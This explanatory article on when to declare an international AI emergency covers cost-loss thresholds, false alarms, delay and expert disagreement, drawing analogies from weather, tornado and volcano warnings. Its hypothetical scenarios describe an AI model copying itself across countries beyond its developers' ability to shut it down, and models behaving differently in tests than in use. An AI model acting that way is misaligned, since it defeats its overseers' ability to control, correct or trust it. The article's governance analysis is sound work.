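# When to declare an international AI emergency: thresholds, false alarms, delay and political pressure

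## What it means to declare an international AI emergency

An emergency declaration is a formal public statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that an event is an emergency. It is meant to prompt governments to release money, agencies to take up powers they do not normally use, and companies and citizens to change what they are doing. The best-known international example comes from public health, where the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). As of December 2026, no international body has a recognised power to declare an AI emergency, and governments have not agreed on when anyone should declare one.

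People who want a rule for declaring an international AI emergency are thinking of a failure or misuse in one place that does damage in many countries. This can happen because a small number of companies build the most capable AI systems and people in nearly every country use them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) list three events that they think call for international attention at once, even before anyone is hurt: a model helping somebody towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of a model's weights from its developer's computers, and a developer's loss of control over its own system. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run a copy.

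### Reporting, escalating, warning, declaring

In a hypothetical case, a company finds that one of its models has copied itself onto computers in three countries and that its engineers cannot switch off the copies. Several quite different things could happen next, and they are easy to confuse.

The company could report the incident to a regulator. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require such reports. By itself, though, a report only informs an official. As The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, puts it, "reporting is not response". The company also may not report the incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI incident, only the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least reason to tell anyone.

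The regulator or a minister could then escalate the matter to higher-level decision-makers or to other governments without saying anything in public. Gomez and colleagues built a test framework for this step that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit only shared information or technical help, and those that other countries can ignore. Because escalation can stay private, officials can pass on a half-confirmed suspicion and drop it if it proves unfounded, but keeping it private also means that the people in danger get no warning.

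Anyone can warn the public. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" and called on them to act urgently, according to an AFP story in the New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). His letter was a warning, but a letter of this kind triggers no fund, plan or legal duty, however senior its author.

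A declaration differs from a warning because its effects have been agreed in advance. Only the authorised body can make one, it goes on the public record, and it changes the obligations or powers of others. It is also much harder to withdraw quietly than a warning given in a phone call between ministries.

Each of these acts can happen without the next. A company may report something that nobody escalates, and governments may confer for weeks without warning anyone. It makes sense to require little evidence for a report and much more for a declaration, because a mistaken report takes up some hours of an official's time, whereas a mistaken declaration could shut down services that millions of people rely on. Many arguments about "the threshold" go wrong because the two sides are thinking of different acts.

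### Incidents, emergencies and crises

Nguyen's 2025 explainer on AI crises for The Future Society distinguishes AI incidents from emergencies and crises, and treats crisis preparation as a policy goal in its own right. Policymakers have come closest to agreeing on what counts as an incident, the least severe of the three. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

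The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based body with contributors from Chinese companies and several European universities, uses nearly the same wording to define an incident. Experts still disagree about borderline cases, however. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, records disputes over whether an incident must involve proven harm, whether deliberate misuse of a working system qualifies, and whether slow social effects such as mass job losses count as incidents.

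At the top of the scale, the same document warns of incidents that "cascade into severe, society-wide crises". The OECD's nearest term is "AI disaster", which Globaia quotes as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or a society. An emergency can reasonably be read as the stage between lesser incidents and a crisis, when urgent and unusual action could still prevent the worst. In a crisis, society's ordinary arrangements have already failed. On that reading, a body that waits for a crisis before declaring an emergency defeats the purpose of declaring one.

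The most usable definition of an AI emergency comes from *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* by Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law at the National University of Singapore. He proposes that it is an extraordinary event that is caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, "risks severe cross-border harm", and is more than any single country can cope with. "Extraordinary" excludes routine failures, and "risks" means that the harm need not have happened yet. The condition about capacity explains why the matter is international, since a state that can handle the event alone does not need a declaration from anyone else.

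Truby's definition must also cover events in which AI is only suspected, or is one of several plausible causes, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof might come late or never. He is surely right about the early hours, but this clause is very broad. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. AI did not cause it, but *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with five years in humanitarian response, describes it as a glimpse of what an AI crisis might look like. If bare suspicion were enough, the opening hours of nearly every large outage would qualify. Truby says the suspicion must be credible and governments should agree beforehand on what makes it so. No government has yet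 written those criteria down for international use, and without them the definition can't separate possible AI emergencies from ordinary outages.

A second difficulty is that defining an emergency as an "event" tends to exclude harms with no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these harms standing conditions. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots, which occurs across borders but did not start on a particular day. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

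### Hits, misses and false alarms

A kitchen smoke alarm illustrates the terms used for warnings. A hit is an alarm that sounds when there is a fire. A miss is a fire for which the alarm stays silent or sounds only after the fire has spread. A false alarm is one that sounds when there is no fire, such as over burnt toast, even if the device worked as designed. A near miss is a fire stopped by luck, whether or not the alarm sounds, as when a tea towel catches on the hob and somebody happens to be standing there with a wet cloth.

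If a smoke alarm goes off ten times in a year and toast causes nine of those alarms, its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, is 0.9. Few households would throw the alarm away, because the nuisance is small compared with a burnt house. Under the cost-loss rule, which makes this comparison exact, a warning is justified when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of warning divided by the loss that the warning would avert.

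A successful emergency declaration can be mistaken for a false alarm. If a smoke alarm sounds and the cook smothers a small fire, anyone who counts only burnt houses will record a false alarm, even though the alarm worked as well as it could have. An AI declaration that led to quick containment would leave a similarly ambiguous record, because there would be no catastrophe to point to and many people would question whether it had been needed.

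Gomez and colleagues describe one AI near miss in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. The researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software act on an account. Little harm resulted, though someone with worse intentions could have done a lot of damage. Under the framework Gomez and colleagues propose, this incident would call only for an alert to other countries.

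Smoke alarms are easy to set in one respect, because people know from long experience how often kitchens burn. A runaway AI system, by contrast, is a case of deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that produces them, or how to value the outcomes. Informed people differ on how likely such a system is, how it would come about, and how much to give up to avoid it.

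### What the existing bodies may do

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, but neither is tasked with declaring an emergency. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance works to build agreement between countries. The Panel published its preliminary report shortly before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 for two days of talks among governments, companies, academics and civil society. In interviews in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Dialogue co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador described it as the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance, and Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that the world lacks the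 right tools for governing AI, both nationally and internationally. The Security Council, which had AI on its agenda in September 2026, can find that a situation threatens international peace, but it does so by a political vote that is subject to veto, not through a procedure designed for AI.

The technical knowledge needed to recognise an AI emergency is mostly in the AI safety and security institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* says it works on shared methods of measurement and evaluation. Governments designed the institutes to give technical support and gave them no enforcement powers, as The Future Society explains. This was deliberate, because companies let the institutes test models before release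 voluntarily and might stop if the testers could also punish them. As a result, the people best able to recognise an AI emergency have no authority to act on what they find. At Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that governments should give the institutes formal crisis mandates, with triggers defined in advance.

The OECD defines terms, collects records of incidents and offers a common format for reporting them. Countries can choose whether to adopt the format. A declaring body could use this work to learn, some time after an incident, roughly what happened.

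Some countries have gone further within their own borders. China's national standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The United States, by contrast, has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society.

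The World Internet Conference reviewed the readiness of 24 countries as of the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were marked gaps in emergency response and in the exchange of risk information across borders. António Guterres is stepping down as UN Secretary-General after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance.

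Proposals to fill the gap differ mostly in how much new structure they would create. Truby wants a system inside the UN, with a named global coordinator and no new agency, because the UN includes countries outside the rival alliances and can hold extraordinary powers to account. The humanitarian worker on the Effective Altruism Forum also leans towards the UN, but doubts that it is still as legitimate as it was. NUS argues for an international agency that a coalition of willing states could start without waiting for everyone. Chatham House suggests the smaller step of having the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which an organisation can do without a treaty.

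### The missing threshold for loss of control

Even a body with full authority to declare an AI emergency would not know when to do so. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It found "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

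Their other findings explain why the gap is hard to close. Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or what the best warning signs would be. Detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to monitor. Containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. The evidence is therefore likely to be poor early on, when a declaration would do the most good.

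Any rule for declaring an AI emergency therefore has to answer five questions.

- On what evidence? The rule must say whether a credible sign is enough or whether somebody must confirm harm first, and how the declaring body gets hold of records that usually sit with a private company.
- By whom? Scientists, a single official or a vote of governments would each judge differently. The affected state, meaning the country where the event is happening and, for AI, also the country that hosts the developer, will have views of its own. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chairs the Global Dialogue, notes that the leading developers are basically in two countries, the United States and China.
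- At what level? A rule may allow only yes or no, or it may have steps, as in the severity scale that Truby recommends, and each step needs a threshold of its own.
- At what cost if wrong? Truby's list of emergency measures includes slowing down high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Both are expensive if the danger turns out to be toast, and a miss could cost far more.
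- Until when? Somebody has to be able to end the emergency, on grounds set out beforehand, or the extraordinary powers that came with it will outlast the reason for them.

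## How probable must a disaster be before a warning is worth giving?

Declaring an emergency has a cost whether or not the disaster happens, but it helps only if the disaster happens. The cost-loss rule gives the probability of disaster above which the expected benefit of declaring exceeds the cost. Meteorologists have applied this reasoning to weather warnings since Anders Ångström wrote about it in 1922. The same calculation works for an AI emergency, though nobody has good numbers for it.

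### Deriving the cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability that the event happens, C the cost of declaring an emergency, such as the business companies lose while services are down, and L the loss if the event happens and nobody has declared one. Let e be the share of L that a declaration averts. It is usually below 1, because some people cannot act on a warning and some damage happens whatever anyone does.

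Take C = 10 and L = 1,000, both in millions of dollars, and e = 0.5. If the declaring body stays silent, it expects to lose pL. If it declares, it pays C for certain and, should the event come, still suffers the half of the loss that the declaration could not prevent. Declaring is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

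declare when p > C / (eL)

Here the threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. Suppose p is exactly 2% on 100 occasions. A body that always stays silent suffers two disasters and loses 1,000 in each, for a total of 2,000. A body that always declares loses 10 on each occasion and 500 in each of the two disasters, which also totals 2,000. If p is 5%, the silent body loses 5,000 and the declaring body loses 3,500, even though no disaster follows 95 of its 100 declarations.

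Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, reaches the same threshold for weather forecasts, which is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. The ratios he collects from real trades are small: 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In each case it pays to act even when bad weather is unlikely. Richardson adds that anyone who fears a single large loss more than its average cost suggests should act at an even lower probability. That surely applies to a government facing a disaster from which the country might not recover.

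### Why a good threshold produces many false alarms

If the body declares an emergency each time the probability of disaster is exactly 2%, and its forecasts are accurate, about 98 of every 100 declarations will be false alarms. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, estimate the costs in Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, by answering an alarm, and a wolf would eat perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. He could be wrong nine times in ten and still help the village, but in the fable the villagers stop listening after two or three false alarms.

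A body's false alarm ratio over all its declarations will be lower than the ratio at the threshold, because in some cases the danger will be well above the minimum. If forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a 2% threshold would give a ratio of about 49%, according to a formula in Roulston and Smith. For rare disasters, most cases that cross the threshold are only a little above it, so the ratio is closer to the 98% at the threshold. Declarations that prevent a disaster can also look like false alarms, which raises the apparent ratio further.

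False alarms can also raise the threshold. If people respond less after several of them, and e drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold becomes 10 / 400, or 2.5%. This assumes that the declaration costs as much as before, which is reasonable if regulators shut services down whether or not the public responds. If people who ignore the warning also avoid their share of the cost, C falls by a fifth too, to 8, and the threshold stays at 2%.

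Roulston and Smith use this second kind of cost and find a different reason to raise the threshold, which is that each warning given on thin evidence weakens the response to all the others. In one of their cases, the plain rule sets the threshold at 1%, but the best threshold is about 30%, and using it halves the expected cost. The reduction is that large only when confident forecasts are common and people are mildly intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith assume the curve linking false alarms to response, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. Experiments and field studies on it disagree.

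### The trade between misses and false alarms

A body that declares emergencies needs a threshold because it cannot always tell real dangers from harmless events. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, describes this problem. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with the pressure inside the eye, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap, so wherever the doctor sets the cutoff, some diseased eyes fall below it and some healthy ones above it.

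Lowering the warning threshold means fewer missed disasters but more false alarms. In Swets and colleagues' breast X-ray example, a strict threshold catches 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women, while a lenient one catches 95 and wrongly flags 50. Only better evidence, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart, can reduce both errors at once.

Suppose an office screens 10,000 worrying AI incidents, 20 of which are the beginning of a disaster. It declares an emergency for 90% of those 20 and for 5% of the harmless incidents.

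| | Disaster coming | No disaster coming |
|---|---|---|
| Body declares | 18 hits | 499 false alarms |
| Body stays silent | 2 misses | 9,481 correct silences |

Two measures with nearly identical names give very different impressions of this office. The false alarm ratio divides false alarms by all declarations, which gives 499 out of 517, or 97%. The false alarm rate, as EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* defines it, divides false alarms by all the occasions when no disaster was coming, which gives 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. Critics of a warning service tend to quote the ratio, though its engineers can truthfully quote the rate. Writers also mix up the terms, as Roulston and Smith do when they write "false alarm rate" but mean the ratio.

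The ratio is so high because disasters are rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged incident is real as

(0.9 × 0.002) / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) = 3.5%

The detector is good, but there are 499 harmless incidents for every real one, so the 5% of harmless incidents that it flags far outnumber the 90% of real ones that it catches. If half of the 10,000 incidents were real, the same detector would have a false alarm ratio of about 5%.

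The average declaration is right 3.5% of the time, which is above the 2% threshold, but this office still declares too often. The threshold applies to the weakest evidence on which the office would declare, not to the average. Suppose it required stronger evidence, and so caught only 70% of the real cases but flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. It would have 14 hits, 6 misses and about 100 false alarms, so its false alarm ratio would still be 88%. With the costs used above, the total would fall from 16,170 to about 14,140, compared with 20,000 for never declaring. The more lenient standard adds four hits and about 400 false alarms, so only about 1% of the extra declarations are right.

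The rule also determines how strong evidence must be to justify a declaration. If 20 in 10,000 cases are real, the evidence must be about ten times more likely to appear when a disaster is coming than when none is. If only two in 10,000 are real, it must be about a hundred times more likely. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point that nobody can set such a threshold without knowing how common the event is, but that rate is unknown for AI disasters.

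US tornado warnings show that when a service raises its threshold without improving its skill, it gives fewer false alarms but misses more disasters. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, compared 31 years of warnings with the tornadoes that followed. Forecasters warned in advance of roughly two-thirds of tornadoes through the 2000s, but only about half from 2013 to 2016. The false alarm ratio, which had been near 75%, also fell. Brooks and Correia estimate that around that level, lowering the ratio by one point lowers detection by about two points. They infer that forecasters began requiring more evidence after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one in Joplin, Missouri, were followed by calls for fewer false alarms. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, so the loss of life may be smaller than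 the percentages suggest. Even so, E&E News reports in *NWS failing to meet tornado warning standards, IG finds* that the service has missed its goals for detection and lead time since 2011.

### When waiting for better evidence pays

A body that has reached its threshold may still want to wait a day, in case tomorrow's evidence shows that the danger was never real. Suppose that p is 4%, twice the threshold, and that a test will settle the matter by tomorrow. In the 96% of cases where there is no danger, waiting saves the 10 that a needless declaration would have cost. In the other 4%, the declaration comes a day late and averts a smaller share of the loss, e′ instead of e. Waiting does more harm than good when

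e − e′ > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / L)

The right-hand side is 24 × 0.01, or 0.24, so the body should declare today if a day's delay would cut the averted share from 0.5 to below 0.26. At a probability of 20%, the right-hand side falls to 0.04, and a delay that cuts the share by more than four percentage points is too long. Real tests seldom settle anything in a day, and a vaguer result is worth less than a conclusive one that takes as long, so the formula gives the most that waiting can be worth.

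Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, derive a formula of the same form for authorities who have enough evidence to evacuate but are tempted to wait for the next volcano bulletin. They replace (1 − p)/p with the odds that the next bulletin will show a lower threat, which are easier to estimate during a crisis. This assumes that every rising threat will end in an eruption, so it favours leaving early. With even odds and their cost-loss ratio of 0.1, people should leave at once if a delay would strand more than an extra tenth of them. Around Naples, where traffic could become gridlocked, they think waiting a day or two would often strand too many people.

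In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald had worked on the more general problem of when an inspector should stop collecting evidence. In Wald's sequential test, the inspector calculates after every observation how many times more probable all the evidence so far is if the danger is real than if it is not. He acts if this ratio is above an upper limit, dismisses the case if it is below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. On average, this takes fewer observations than any test with the same error rates and a number of observations fixed beforehand. But the test assumes that the danger is either present or absent from the start and that nothing gets worse during the inspection. That might suit an inquiry into whether a model already has some dangerous ability.

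Monitoring a system in use is a different problem, because the system may behave normally for months and then change. Quickest-change detection looks for the method that detects the change soonest for a given rate of false alarms. In a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, the monitor keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and sounds the alarm when it passes a fixed line. Raising the line reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, which grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Each tenfold cut in false alarms, such as from one a month to one every ten months, therefore adds about the same number of observations to the delay. Whether a service can wait for those observations depends on how fast the damage spreads. If a model is copying itself from one computer to the next, e could fall sharply within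 hours.

### The rule applied to eruptions

Volcanologists have taken the rule further than most. Marzocchi and Woo calculate the threshold for Vesuvius per resident. A three-month evacuation costs about 8,000 euros a person in lost economic output. They infer the value of a life from an Italian scheme that offered families 30,000 euros to move away from the volcano. That is about 8,600 euros a person to remove a 1% lifetime risk of dying in an eruption. It implies a value of roughly 860,000 euros a life, which they round down to 800,000. They estimate that evacuating before an eruption would save about 10% of residents, because simulations show a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash) covering 10 to 20% of the surrounding area, and some residents would not get out in time. The threshold is therefore 8,000 / (0.1 × 800,000), or 10%.

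At that probability most volcanologists would still call an eruption unlikely. Marzocchi and Woo note that in evacuation exercises near Naples and Auckland, some scientists wanted a reasonably high probability before calling for an evacuation. Waiting protects a scientist from blame for a false alarm but leaves the residents at risk. Doubling the value placed on a life would halve the 10% threshold, which also depends heavily on e. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area west of Naples with many possible vents, Marzocchi and Woo divide the land into small squares and assume that a flow kills everyone still in a square it reaches. This puts e close to 1, and the threshold for evacuating a square is then a 1% chance of a flow reaching it.

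Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, estimate what acting on forecasts would have saved. Their machine-learning model reads the last 96 hours of seismic data and gives a score between 0 and 1 for an eruption in the next 48. They tested it on volcanoes that they had left out of its training data, and counted a warning whenever the score passed a chosen line. The measure of success is potential economic value (PEV), the fraction of the avoidable loss that the forecasts would have saved:

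PEV = 1 − (C × b + L × m) / L

Here C is the cost of a false alarm, b is the number of false alarms, L is the loss from a missed eruption, and m is the fraction of eruptions missed. A perfect forecast scores 1 and never acting scores 0. A negative score means the forecasts did more harm than good. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have raised 40 false alarms and predicted the eruption. If a false alarm costs $1 million and a missed eruption costs $400 million, PEV is 1 − 40/400, or 0.9.

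| Volcano | Eruptions in the test | Assumed cost of a false alarm / a miss, in millions of dollars | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | 5 | 0.5 / 20 | 36% |
| Ontake, Japan | 1 | 1 / 400 | 90% |
| Ruapehu, New Zealand | 2 | 0.5 / 75 | 46% |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 5 | 0.5 / 30 | 40% |

These figures overstate the value of the forecasts because Ardid and colleagues assume that everyone obeys each warning and that evacuation removes all danger to life, which amounts to setting e at 1. If warnings at Ontake had averted only half the loss, the saving would drop from 90% to 40%. The losses at Ruapehu and Copahue are also hypothetical, as neither has had a recent eruption with mass casualties, and a single eruption at Ontake is weak evidence. The percentages look more reliable than the dollar totals. A reported saving of about $220 million at Whakaari is hard to reconcile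 with five eruptions at $20 million each, or $100 million in all.

The model's score is not a probability, so it should not be compared with a probability threshold like 2% or 10%. At Whakaari, the system would have been most valuable with a score threshold of about 0.85 to 0.90, but Ardid and colleagues could know that only in hindsight. For a new service they recommend a threshold of 0.65 to 0.70, because it remains useful over a wide range of assumed costs. They also suggest keeping a warning in place until the score has stayed low for several days, so that it does not repeatedly switch on and off. Run this way from 2015 to 2020, the system would have had Whakaari under warning on 118 of 1,645 days, including the run-up to the eruption that killed 22 people in December 2019. Tour operators would have borne most of the cost of closing Whakaari on those days, and most of the people protected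 would have been their customers.

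## Choosing a threshold when nobody agrees on the probabilities

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can calculate the chances, as insurers do for house fires, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Researchers now use the term deep uncertainty for the hardest cases, such as the questions of policy a century ahead in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as doubt or disagreement about at least one of the model, the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, reserves the term for uncertainty that probabilities cannot handle, which includes cases where the experts cannot agree on the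 numbers.

### Which parts of an AI emergency are deeply uncertain

No AI disaster of the feared size has happened, so there is no base rate and nobody can check a forecaster's past record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. They disagreed this widely even though the answer to the question is easy to check.

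Experts also dispute the risk models, including those of how loss of control would come about, and nobody knows how far the harm would reach. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes uncertainty about both what the most capable AI models will do to whom and how likely it is. In the cost-loss rule, that makes the loss L as uncertain as the probability p. It may also be unclear whether AI caused an incident. If there is a 50% chance that AI caused an outage, and a 4% chance of disaster if it did, then p is 2%, but the 50% and the 4% are both guesses.

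Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of catastrophe from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) down to 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks), but many of the people quoted gave no time frame, and they mean different things by "doom". Putting the same question to everyone would narrow the range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a million deaths could be much less likely than those estimates suggest. A body deciding whether to declare an emergency needs a narrower estimate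 than any of these, the chance that the incident it faces is the start of a disaster.

### Three experts and two averages

Suppose a model has copied itself onto computers in three countries, and the declaring body asks three experts how likely a disaster is. A sceptic says 0.1%, a moderate says 2% and a pessimist says 20%. As in the earlier example, declaring costs $10 million, a disaster causes a loss of $1,000 million, and declaring averts half of that loss, so the threshold is 2%. The table shows what each choice costs, in millions of dollars, and its average cost under each expert's estimate.

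| | No disaster | Disaster | Sceptic right (0.1%) | Moderate right (2%) | Pessimist right (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | 10 | 510 | 10.5 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 200 |

Averaging the three probabilities, the obvious method, gives 7.4%. That is well over the threshold, so the body declares an emergency. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root. The odds here are about 0.001, 0.020 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 0.017, a probability of about 1.7%, so the body does not declare. The median estimate is exactly at the threshold. Most ministers would leave the choice of averaging method to an assistant, but with these three estimates it can determine whether the body declares an emergency.

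Which average is right depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three has the correct model and nobody knows which, each should get a one-in-three chance of being right. The expected loss is then 74 from staying silent and 47 from declaring, the same as with a single probability of 7.4%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly recommends the plain average when there is no reason to prefer one expert over another. For estimates of 1% and 10%, the plain average is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%.

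One argument for pooling odds is that if a new log file doubles every expert's odds, their geometric mean doubles as well, so it makes no difference whether the panel takes in the evidence before or after pooling. Plain averages lack this property. *Support for Geometric Pooling* also shows that, outside trivial cases, a plain weighted average cannot match what a Bayesian would conclude after learning the others' opinions. The 7.4% may also be too high, because random errors near 0 or 1 have more room on one side than on the other and so pull an average towards 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* recommends correcting for this by pushing averages back towards 0 or 1. Squaring the odds, one way to do this, would turn 7.4% into 0.6%.

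Each method also lets a single expert decide the outcome. With the plain average, any one of the three experts can force a declaration by saying 6% or more, even if the other two say zero. With pooled odds, a sceptic can block a declaration by giving a very low estimate. If the sceptic says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the plain average hardly changes, but the pooled odds fall to about 0.2%. Experts who know the method can exaggerate their estimates to get the result they want.

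The gap is just as large in real surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A declaring body with a threshold of 10% could have used the mean to justify declaring an emergency or the median to justify not declaring one. It should choose its method for combining estimates before the crisis, when nobody yet knows which answer the method will give.

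### Using several probabilities, or none

The body could also keep the whole set of its members' probabilities instead of pooling them, an option included in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) gives a rule for acting on such a set. The body calculates the expected result of each option under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. In the table, the worst figure is 200 for silence and 110 for declaring, so the body declares.

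Both of those figures come from the pessimist's column because, with these costs, the highest probability always gives the worst expected result. The rule therefore amounts to applying the 2% threshold to the highest probability on the panel. Evidence can still change the decision. If the pessimist reads the logs and drops to 1%, the highest probability is the moderate's 2% and the choice becomes a tie. But whoever picks the panel has a great deal of power over the result. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets a stricter standard, under which a choice is objectively rational only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. Neither choice meets that standard here, since silence does better under the sceptic's probability and declaring does better under the pessimist's.

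Maximin uses no probabilities. It compares the worst outcome of each option, and declaring is better under this rule because its worst-case loss is 510, compared with 1,000 for silence. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Declaring when no disaster was coming gives a regret of 10, while staying silent before a disaster gives a regret of 490, the difference between 1,000 and 510. Declaring has the smaller maximum regret, so it is also the better option under this rule.

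Manski (2020) warns in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that people confuse maximin with minimax regret, which agree only in special cases. If declaring cost 300 instead of 10, maximin would still favor declaring, because the worst-case loss would be 800, against 1,000 for silence. Minimax regret would favor silence, because a needless declaration would now cause a regret of 300, and silence at most 200. Under the cost-loss rule, maximin amounts to treating the disaster as certain, and minimax regret to giving it a probability of 50%.

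That is why, at the original costs, both rules require a declaration however weak the evidence is. They would require one even if all three experts put the chance at one in a billion, and another the next day for a different incident. Any event qualifies if somebody can describe a path from it to a disaster.

Manski suggests diversifying, with different places trying different policies and everyone learning from the results. If the body could restrict any share of AI services, with costs and benefits proportional to that share, the minimax-regret choice would be to restrict 98% of them. Diversifying suits a pandemic better than an AI model that copies itself, because the model could do its damage from the places that stayed open.

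### Precaution on both sides

Governments have written a version of this reasoning into law as the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental damage. In the case of the three experts, this means the body can't justify silence by saying that nobody has proved the danger. It doesn't settle whether to declare an emergency, because whether a declaration is cost-effective depends on the probability that the experts dispute. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is much stronger. It calls for precautions even where science has not established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever carries out the activity. Under that version, the body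 would declare an emergency and the developer would have to show that the model is harmless.

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because precautions create risks of their own. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest.

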